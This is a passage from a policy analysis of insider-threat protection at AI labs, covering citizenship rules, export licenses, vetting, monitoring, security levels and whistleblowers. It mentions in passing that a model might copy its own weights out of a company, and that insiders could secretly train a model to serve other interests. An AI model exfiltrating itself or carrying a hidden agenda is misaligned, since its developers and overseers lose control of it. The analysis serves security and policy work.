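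The rule also excludes far more honest people than thieves. The earlier example had a company with 10,000 staff and two thieves. If 3,000 of the staff were non-citizens, including both thieves, the company would turn away 2,998 honest people to stop the two thieves, and that is the best case for exclusion. Fewer than 0.1 percent of those excluded would be thieves, compared with nearly 2 percent of those flagged by the monitoring software in that example. Wrongly excluding an engineer also does more harm than wrongly flagging one, because the excluded engineer loses the job, while an analyst can clear the flagged one in a couple of hours.

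### What the clearance rules allow

Section 117.10(k) of the Code of Federal Regulations requires contractors to "make every effort" to keep non-citizens out of jobs that may require access to classified information. The rule applies equally to permanent residents and people on temporary visas. Naturalized citizens are eligible for access on the same terms as people born in the United States, and they can prove their citizenship with a naturalization certificate instead of a birth certificate.

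The exception for non-citizens is the limited access authorization. The non-citizen must have unique or unusual skills that a specific government contract urgently needs, and the contract must be one for which no cleared or clearable citizen is readily available. A senior official at the contracting agency must approve the request. The authorization does not count as a clearance. It covers information classified no higher than Secret and ends with the project, according to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*.

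It also never covers certain kinds of information, including:

- nuclear weapons data and intelligence
- information about securing government communications
- classified information that another government supplied
- anything that US officials have not approved for release to the person's own country

The last restriction would make an authorization almost useless to a Chinese engineer, because US officials are very unlikely to approve the release of classified information to China. An engineer from Britain or Australia would have better prospects.

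The exception also requires a government contract, so an AI company couldn't get an authorization for an engineer whose skills it needed only for a commercial chatbot. If Congress extended the clearance rules to commercial models without changing the exception, a company couldn't use it to keep even its best foreign researcher working on those models.

### Whether model code would require a clearance

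Commercial code normally falls outside the classification system. The government could have required a clearance for access to Ding's files only if it had gained control of the information, or if Congress had created a new legal category for it, as it did for nuclear weapons data.

Someone would then have had to define the category. A broad definition would cover ordinary engineering documents that thousands of people use, while a narrow one limited to model weights would leave out the chip designs that Ding took.

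### What espionage statistics can show

Two studies have data on where spies come from. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig 2017), written for the Defense Department's personnel security research center (PERSEREC), covers 209 US citizens. Most had been convicted, and the rest include people who fled or died before trial. *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh 2021) covers 1,485 people of any nationality who spied on US soil from 1990 to 2019. Nowrasteh works at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally favors more immigration.

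| | People | US-born | Foreign-born |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbig, all | 209 | 76% | 24% |
| Herbig, began spying in 1990 or later | 67 | 66% | 34% |
| Nowrasteh, all | 1,485 | 39% | 60% |
| Nowrasteh, without arms-export cases | 670 | 44% | 56% |

The studies seem to conflict on whether most spies are American-born because they counted different groups. Everyone in Herbig's study was a US citizen, so her foreign-born spies had all been naturalized, and her figures don't measure how often non-citizens spy.

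They do show how much espionage a citizens-only rule would not prevent. By her figures, 138 of the 209 held a clearance when they began spying. One was Benjamin Bishop, a retired Army officer working as a contractor in Hawaii, who gave classified information to a Chinese graduate student with whom he was having an affair. He reported her to security officials but changed her name to a man's.

A rule based on citizenship would exclude neither naturalized nor native-born citizens, but supporters of stricter rules can cite another of Herbig's findings. Among people who began spying in 1990 or later, 17 of the 23 naturalized citizens had divided loyalties as a motive, compared with 13 of the 44 born in the United States. The numbers are small, and Herbig warns against attributing the rise in divided loyalties only to naturalized citizens, although they account for nine of the 12 additional people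 with that motive since the 1980s.

Nowrasteh's figures are the better evidence for exclusion. In his data, foreign-born people were nearly six times as likely as native-born Americans to be identified as spies in a given year. More than half of his cases are violations of the Arms Export Control Act, many by people who sent weapons to Mexican drug cartels. Without the arms cases, foreign-born people were still nearly five times as likely to be identified as spies. People born in China were about 42 times as likely, with one identified spy a year for every 614,000 people.

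These rates don't apply to an AI lab. Nowrasteh counts visitors as well as residents in the foreign population, and includes children and retirees in the native-born population. An engineer with access to chip designs has far more opportunity to steal them than a tourist or a retiree. Neither study compares foreign and American engineers with the same access, which would be the useful comparison.

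Nowrasteh also sorted people by birthplace, so Gong and Samaneh Ghandali would both count as foreign-born, even though they were citizens and eligible for clearances. The share of spies that a citizens-only rule would have stopped must therefore be lower than 60 percent.

Nowrasteh warns that his sample may not represent all spies. If prosecutors look mainly for Chinese spies, they will find more of them. They may also quietly deport a spy from a friendly country or drop the matter. He concludes that the danger does not justify banning immigration from China, but that the government should keep excluding individuals who pose a threat.

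A foreign government can also recruit Americans. Of the 276 people in Nowrasteh's data who spied for China, 62 percent were born in China and 24 percent in the United States, according to the Cato Institute. Many thieves do not act for a foreign government at all. Outside the arms cases, 177 people acted for personal gain or for someone else in the United States, slightly more than the 175 who acted for China.

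### Why a company can't simply copy the rule

A private company could not adopt the citizens-only rule for its commercial jobs, because section 1324b of title 8 of the U.S. Code prohibits employers with four or more staff from discriminating by citizenship status against certain protected people when they hire or fire.

The protected group includes citizens, refugees, people with asylum and recent permanent residents. Permanent residents lose the protection if they don't apply for naturalization within six months of becoming eligible, according to a Justice Department summary. The group excludes people on student or temporary work visas. A company could therefore have turned down Soroor Ghandali because of her visa without breaking this particular ban, but Khosravi might have been protected, depending on when he became eligible for citizenship and whether he applied.

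A company that rejected only people from China would also be subject to the federal ban on discrimination by national origin. Section 1324b applies that ban to smaller employers, and the Civil Rights Act of 1964 applies it to larger ones.

The ban on citizenship discrimination has an exception for limits that a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires, or that the attorney general considers essential for doing business with a government agency. The Justice Department's *Understanding the Immigration and Nationality Act's Anti-Discrimination Provision* explains that without such a requirement, an employer may not have a policy of hiring only citizens. A Justice Department flyer (2019) describes these requirements as "rare".

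A company can thus require citizenship for a job that needs a clearance, but not for a similar job on its chatbot. Fear of espionage alone does not create an exception. The government could create one without new legislation by writing a citizenship requirement into a contract for a particular model, but it would cover only the team working on that contract.

### Export licenses for foreign staff

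Export controls can restrict foreign employees even when nothing is classified. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States legally counts as an export to that person's country (Just Security, *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, 2026), and the company may need a license first. Permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum normally don't count as foreign persons.

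A company can apply for an export license directly, whereas a clearance requires a government customer to sponsor it. Each application covers one person, and officials review that person's résumé to assess the risk that the technology will reach someone who shouldn't have it. They can approve a Chinese national and attach conditions, such as limits on what she may access. While they decide, the company has to keep her away from the controlled work.

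Nationals of some partner countries can see certain technology without a license, but there is no comparable exception for Chinese nationals. Military technology falls under stricter arms regulations, with a policy of denying licenses for Chinese nationals. Just Security suggests that a lab might have to keep Chinese staff out of tests designed to draw weapons information from a model, which is a much smaller restriction than keeping them out of the lab.

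In 2026 the government briefly imposed a far broader restriction. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls on June 30, after negotiations.

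Officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models at all US labs, according to a report in The Information that Just Security cites. They reportedly dropped the idea from an executive order after companies objected. The Anthropic order shows that the government could impose much of that restriction through export controls, without using classification or security clearances.

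### What the companies would lose

About 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or had studied abroad as of July 2023, according to an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that Just Security cites. That figure includes naturalized citizens and Americans with foreign degrees, who could keep their jobs under a citizens-only rule. If half of the group were non-citizens, the rule would exclude about a third of the country's leading researchers. The actual share of non-citizens is unknown, and the labs don't publish their own figures.

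Dependence on people trained in China appears to be growing. Of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier, according to MacroPolo, a research group that tracks AI talent. These figures cover researchers worldwide, so they describe the pool that American companies recruit from.

Companies could try to hire more Americans, since only 28 percent of workers with degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics have jobs in those fields, according to the National Academies' *National Science, Technology, and Security Roundtable Capstone* (2025). But a biology graduate who works in sales can't quickly replace someone who has trained large models for five years.

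Many of the excluded researchers would presumably keep working on AI somewhere else. China recruits them, and a researcher who moves there can lawfully take years of experience with her, as long as she takes no trade secrets. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, calls exclusion by nationality "strategic self-harm", partly because it would speed up China's efforts to develop its own capacity. He prefers openness by default, with targeted safeguards in clearly defined sensitive fields.

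These are forecasts about a policy that no one has tried for long. The June order lasted 18 days, too short to show how many people would leave. Some researchers might stay if the company offered them other work at the same pay. Others might expect a rule to cover them and leave before it did.

### Suspicion and the China Initiative

The Justice Department's China Initiative shows what can go wrong when the government looks for spies by country. The department started it in 2018 to combat trade secret theft and other Chinese espionage. One goal was to develop a strategy for dealing with "non-traditional collectors", such as researchers in universities and laboratories.

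Nowrasteh argued in 2021 that pressure to find spies would lead prosecutors to bring marginal cases, such as those over false statements or taxes. He also found that officials had published many anecdotes about Chinese espionage but almost no data for comparing China with other countries.

Several prosecutions of academics failed. In September 2021 a judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, and in January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT. Prosecutors had accused both men of hiding ties to China but had charged neither with stealing secrets. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative in February 2022.

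Chen was a US citizen, so a rule based only on citizenship would have treated him like any other citizen. But suspicion of a country can easily spread to Americans whose families came from it. Nowrasteh's data do not support that suspicion. US-born Americans of Chinese descent make up about 1.1 percent of the population and 0.9 percent of native-born spies.

The number of researchers who left because of the initiative is harder to estimate, because the pandemic, tighter visa rules and Chinese recruitment programs all affected the same people in the same years. But a scientist can lose years of work to a failed prosecution, and colleagues who watch it happen have a reason to look for jobs elsewhere, even if they have done nothing wrong.

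### The case for exclusion despite the costs

Supporters of exclusion reply that vetting can't remove the risk, because an honest person may come under pressure later. According to New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026), eleven senators urged the energy secretary in January 2026 to ban Chinese citizens from the national laboratories. They argued that Chinese law compels citizens to help the intelligence services and that Beijing can reach people abroad. An engineer could pass a background check this year and have someone threaten her parents the next.

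This is a serious objection to relying on vetting alone. But coercion has been a rare motive among the American spies in Herbig's study, falling from seven people in the earliest group to at most two in the latest. Her data leave out non-citizens and end in 2015, so they can't rule out that China now puts more pressure on its nationals abroad. Citizens can face the same threat, since a naturalized engineer may also have parents in Shanghai. No evidence at Ding's trial suggested that anyone had coerced him.

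Some supporters of excluding non-citizens also worry about naturalized citizens. *The Rocha Spy Case*, published by the Center for Immigration Studies, a group that favors less immigration, cites the case of Manuel Rocha, a Colombian-born American diplomat who spied for Cuba for decades. Cuban intelligence probably recruited him before he became a citizen. His case suggests that naturalization doesn't prove loyalty, but it is weak support for a citizens-only rule, which would have let him in.

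The best argument for exclusion is that preventing one theft might be worth losing many good researchers if the stolen model could help a rival government build weapons or catch up by several years. Whether it is worth it depends mostly on how many jobs the rule covers. Suppose that losing a non-citizen researcher costs a company $500,000 a year. Excluding 3,000 of them would cost $1.5 billion a year, while excluding only the 15 who can copy the weights of the company's best model would cost $7.5 million, which is much easier to justify.

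The smaller ban would also have missed Ding, who took chip and data center designs rather than model weights. His lawyers said a large number of people could open those files. If so, to cover the files Google would have had to apply the ban to a large part of its workforce or first reduce the number of people with access.

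## Vetting and monitoring at AI companies outside the clearance system

An AI company can limit access to its trade secrets without the government's permission, and it can also take most of the other steps that might have stopped Linwei Ding. Google already logged his uploads, barred employees from doing competing work outside the company, and told them to report remote work from abroad. It could have combined the records from these measures without a clearance system.

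The main thing a company lacks is the government's information. For example, it can't check an engineer's account of her travels against border records, as the government can.

| Part of the clearance system | Can a company copy it for commercial work? |
|---|---|
| An official who combines records from different departments | Yes |
| Monitoring of computer activity | Yes, with notice to staff in some states |
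| Access limited to what each job requires | Yes |
| Training, and a duty to report worrying conduct by colleagues | Yes |
| Self-reports of foreign travel and outside jobs | Mostly, but the company can't check them against border records |
| Court and credit records | Partly, with the person's consent |
| Border, intelligence and FBI criminal records | No |
| Polygraphs | Only in narrow cases |

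In some ways a company's own program can go further than the NISPOM rule. It can cover the network that holds the model code and every employee, including non-citizens such as Ding who could not hold an ordinary clearance. It can also require every engineer to report any outside job, foreign or domestic, which SEAD 3 does not.

The travel check is the hardest part for a company to replace. It was the only one of the government's seven automated checks that would clearly have turned up something about Ding. A company can look for logins from foreign IP addresses, as Google did, but an engineer who leaves her laptop at home while she meets investors in Shanghai won't trigger that alert.

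### Legal limits on background checks and polygraphs

A company that wants to know more about an engineer's past usually hires a background-check firm. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the company to tell her about the check in a separate document and get her written permission. Before rejecting her because of the report, the company must give her a copy.

California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, adds its own rules for reports on a person's character and way of life. According to Just Security, the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act requires an employer that orders such a report to tell the person in writing the nature and scope of the inquiry and let them request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent companies from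 checking for foreign influence, because a company should not share a counterintelligence assessment with a job candidate.

Lyons has a point. A firm might report that an applicant has written papers with someone at a Chinese military laboratory. If she works for that laboratory, she can learn from her copy of the report what the company knows. But if the firm has confused her with another researcher of the same name, the copy may be her only chance to correct the mistake.

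Some government jobs require a polygraph, but the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from even asking for one. The act makes an exception when a company is investigating a specific loss, such as one from industrial espionage, and reasonably suspects an employee who had access to the missing property. The employee can still refuse the test, and the company can't fire her solely for refusing or failing it.

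Google might have been able to use that exception on December 8, 2023, after it caught Ding uploading files. Companies probably lose little by being unable to test their whole staff, because thieves are so rare that most of the people who failed would be honest.

### What the US government offered in 2026

The White House issued three documents in 2026 that could have dealt with insiders at AI companies. Only one of them mentions vetting staff.

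The first was Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2. The order's text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), uses the term "insider-risk" once. It calls for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. That access would be subject to "appropriate" requirements on insider risk, confidentiality and several other matters. These requirements seem intended to protect a developer's model while government staff are handling it. They don't obviously apply to the developer's own engineers, and the same section rules out using the order to create a mandatory licensing system.

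The framework itself might contain more, but the government has kept it private. Officials met with the leading companies about it at the White House in early August, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers.

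The second document is more promising. On June 5, the president signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Section 4(c) gave defense, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced American AI. The partnerships may include:

- sharing intelligence about threats
- joint exercises in which people attack AI systems to find weaknesses
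- "assisting with personnel vetting"
- joint security research
- better physical and cyber security for data centers
- technical support like that given to defense companies

The 120 days ended on October 3, but it is unclear whether any help with vetting has begun. The memorandum requires the agencies to form the partnerships but does not specify what they must include, so officials could have met the deadline with intelligence briefings alone. Section 4(c) does not require them to announce anything, and a company might prefer to keep an arrangement quiet. The help also depends on available funding, and no company can sue to make the agencies provide it.

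People outside government were still asking for more help after the deadline. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argued on November 30 that Washington must treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes a similar case, arguing that the government's intelligence and security experience would help AI companies.

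Government help with vetting could fill the gap in travel records. With an engineer's consent, a company could send her name to an agency, which would check its records and advise whether to give her access. The agency would have to repeat the check after hiring, since Ding's first known upload came about three years after he joined Google. Repeated checks would give the company something close to continuous vetting without a clearance.

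The third document was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia on September 29. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

1. controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
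2. an internal team that checks those controls
3. an independent outside auditor
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

None of the layers, as Mascellino describes them, covers vetting or monitoring employees. The accord is voluntary, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves.

Still, a company could use the fourth layer against insiders. An insider threat team that could report directly to an independent board committee would have somewhere to take suspicions about a senior executive such as Peter Williams, who oversaw Trenchant's inquiry into his own theft.

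### The European Union's code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific about staff than any of these American documents. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter promise to set a security goal that accounts for insider threats. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code that summer, while Meta refused.

The code calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have or could reasonably get access to unreleased model weights, and on those with access to the systems that control who can reach the weights. It also calls for training on how to recognize and report insider threats. Some of its insider measures address the risk that a model will copy its own weights out of the company. A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose.

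Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognized way to show that it complies with the EU's binding AI Act. The code therefore has more force than the White House accord, though it is much less detailed than the clearance rules. It has no equivalent of SEAD 3's list of events that employees must report, and European officials do not run checks on anyone.

It would probably not have required a background check on Ding, who took chip and data center designs, unless he also had access to model weights. A check when Google hired him probably would not have helped anyway.

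### What the companies do on their own

AI companies have been hiring counterintelligence staff quickly. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reported the figures below in mid-November. Reuters compiled them from data provided by Revelio Labs, a workforce data company.

| Company | Hired in 2024 | Hired in 2025 | Hired in 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
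| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | Not reported | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | Not reported | Not reported | 16 |

Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. If all 56 of Anthropic's hires stayed and earned salaries in that range, they would cost between $11 million and $28 million a year, which is a small amount for a company of Anthropic's size. Finding qualified people may be harder. A former Secret Service agent told Reuters that demand for people with relevant experience exceeds supply.

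The figures don't show how many of these people watch employees and how many track outside hackers. At least some of Anthropic's watch employees. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which summarizes a Financial Times investigation, reports that the company has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that monitor its own staff. Anthropic told the newspaper that it has strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. In its IPO filing, the company warns that people have applied for jobs under false identities and that governments or competitors could put pressure on staff after they join.

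Companies are also dividing up their offices. OpenAI has put turnstiles and tented areas inside some of its buildings, and it keeps its public and private meeting rooms in separate zones with different access rules. Meta's superintelligence lab has a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice presidents need approval to visit. These barriers would not have kept Samaneh Ghandali from most of what she allegedly took, because she had legitimate access to it, but they reduce what each employee can reach.

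Some companies also have technical protections against insiders. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that two people would have to authorize access to its model weights and that it would limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold them. Speed limits work well for weights because the files are so large. At a limit of one megabyte a second, for example, copying out a 200-gigabyte model would take more than two days, which gives security staff time to notice. But copying out 14,000 pages of documents, roughly what Ding took, would take less than 25 minutes at 100 kilobytes a page.

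### OpenAI's earlier lapses

OpenAI left much of its technical work open to its own staff for years, according to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne. Five people familiar with the matter said staff had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board, in some cases before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some of them concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

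The main complaint was about a single large repository that held most of OpenAI's code. Anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity used to provide some protection because a thief would have had trouble finding the valuable parts, but an AI agent can now search for those parts.

OpenAI replied that the repository does not contain model weights or other critical details of its models, and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It also said it invests heavily in protection against insiders. Both accounts could be accurate, because the complaints go back several years and the company has since restricted access to some work.

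OpenAI seems to have decided that it had a security problem. In August 2026, two months before the arrest of the engineer accused of hiding a recorder in its offices, it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of the sources. That would be a much larger commitment than hiring 22 counterintelligence specialists, and it presumably took the engineers away from other useful work. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense.

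### RAND's third security level

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were not secure enough to keep out skilled government hackers. The report used a five-level scale that the research organization RAND introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Level 1 security should stop amateurs, and Level 5 should stop the most capable governments even when they make a particular theft a top priority. Level 3 should probably stop organized cybercriminals and insiders.

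The ratings are less precise than they sound. Security assessments placed both companies "at or below" Level 3, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), a summary of the newspaper's report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully" at that level, which could mean they are missing one measure or several.

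Level 3 matters most for insider threats. RAND's recommendations include keeping the weights on a small number of monitored systems, reducing the number of people who can access them and running an insider threat program. A company that does all of this should be able to stop a disgruntled engineer acting alone from stealing a model, but it would probably need a higher level to stop one backed by a foreign intelligence service.

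In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques.

RAND's levels measure how well a company protects model weights, so they are a poor guide to how well it protects its other secrets. A company could reach Level 3 and still lose its chip designs to an engineer like Ding, or its research plans to someone with a recorder.

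AI companies also face sabotage by insiders, such as secretly training a model to serve someone else's interests. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends access controls, logs that nobody can alter and insider threat programs as defenses. A limit on how fast data can leave the network would not stop a saboteur, because she doesn't need to take a large file, so the company would have to notice what she changed.

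Higher security levels would require more from staff and probably from the government. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program to reach the top level, with personnel security as one of its five parts. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants the government to help operators of advanced AI data centers screen and monitor personnel. Rosen warned that some of the necessary steps, including tighter limits on employees' access, could slow the companies' research.

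### Vetting that depends on access

Khawam and Schnabel, writing in Just Security in July 2026, propose that labs vet each employee according to how much harm that person could do. Their main concern is export controls, and they want labs to adopt a technology control plan, which defense and chip companies have used for decades to decide which foreign employees may see controlled technology. Vetting is one part of such a plan, along with training, computer security and locked doors.

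| What the employee can do | Vetting |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | A check of immigration status and government watch lists |
| Use unreleased models, or test models for dangerous weapons or hacking abilities | A review of the person's foreign contacts |
| Move raw model weights or turn off a model's safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and a judgment based on the government's adjudicative guidelines |

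The review of foreign contacts comes from the arms export rules. It covers regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, business or financial ties, and other conduct that suggests the person might pass on technology. Nationality alone does not decide the result, so an engineer with Chinese citizenship and no worrying ties could keep her job.

The main advantage of this approach is that it limits the strictest checks to a few people. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, of whom 50 can move the weights. If strict vetting wrongly raises a concern about 2 percent of honest people a year, applying it to everyone would put about 100 innocent employees under suspicion annually, compared with about one if the lab applied it only to the 50.

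Khawam and Schnabel also want labs to log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' responses. An unreleased model can produce controlled information on request, so an engineer might obtain it without opening a sensitive file. Records of who opened which file, which are enough in most industries, would miss this.

Their tiers are based mainly on what employees can do with models, which leaves a gap for thefts like Ding's. He worked on software for data centers, so under a literal reading he would have gone through the lightest checks. A lab could fix this by adding chip designs and training code to the list, but it would first have to reduce the number of people who can open those files, as it would with a ban on non-citizens.

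The plan also focuses mainly on foreign employees. Samaneh Ghandali was a US citizen when she allegedly took Google's files, so the export rules would not have treated her as a foreign person. If a lab based vetting only on access, its vetting would cover her.

### Privacy, trust and whistleblowers

Strict vetting would require an engineer to tell her employer about her relatives abroad, her debts and perhaps her relationships. She might reasonably want to keep these from her manager. The vetting files would also be valuable to spies, who could use them to find an employee with money problems or a parent in Shanghai. Hackers have already stolen such files from the government, and a lab below RAND's third security level might not guard them any better.

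Khawam and Schnabel suggest leaving sensitive information with the government, which would send the lab only a recommendation. They also suggest that Congress override the conflicting parts of California's law, but only for certain sensitive AI jobs. This would solve Lyons's problem and keep details of the engineer's private life from her manager.

But it would create a worse problem for anyone the government misjudged. A clearance holder can see the government's reasons and contest them at a hearing, while an AI engineer whose employer received only a recommendation against her might never learn that there was a mistake. Any such system should at least tell her the decision and let an independent official review the evidence, even if she can't see all of it.

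Trust among colleagues is harder to protect with a procedure. AI researchers are used to reading one another's code, and a company that suddenly restricts access to most of it will slow some of them down and make others resentful. If the company mostly questions staff from China, those employees may conclude that it doesn't want them. Fear of the consequences may also stop their colleagues from reporting small worries, as it did in Jack Teixeira's unit, so the company could end up with less information than before.

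Monitoring could also discourage people from reporting wrongdoing. Software that detects an engineer sending files to a foreign start-up will also detect one sending a safety report to a regulator or a journalist. OpenAI's security problems became public partly because people familiar with them talked to Reuters. Those people might have stayed silent if they had expected the company to search their messages.

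It can be hard to tell whether a company fired an employee for leaking or for raising security concerns. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, after he sent the board a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to keep out foreign spies. Aschenbrenner said the company accused him of leaking information and that the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI said his concerns did not lead to it. Other employees with similar worries could not easily tell who was right, and some may have decided not to write a memo of their own.

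Since 2016, federal law has protected whistleblowers from trade secret liability if they confidentially give a secret to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. This doesn't cover giving the secret to a reporter, and it doesn't stop a company from finding out who disclosed it.

A company can reduce the danger by limiting what its insider threat team may search for. It could let software flag large transfers of code and weights but require a lawyer outside the team to approve any search of a named employee's messages. It could also exclude its internal complaint channel from monitoring. A thief might then hide files in a complaint, but capping the size of attachments could limit that risk.
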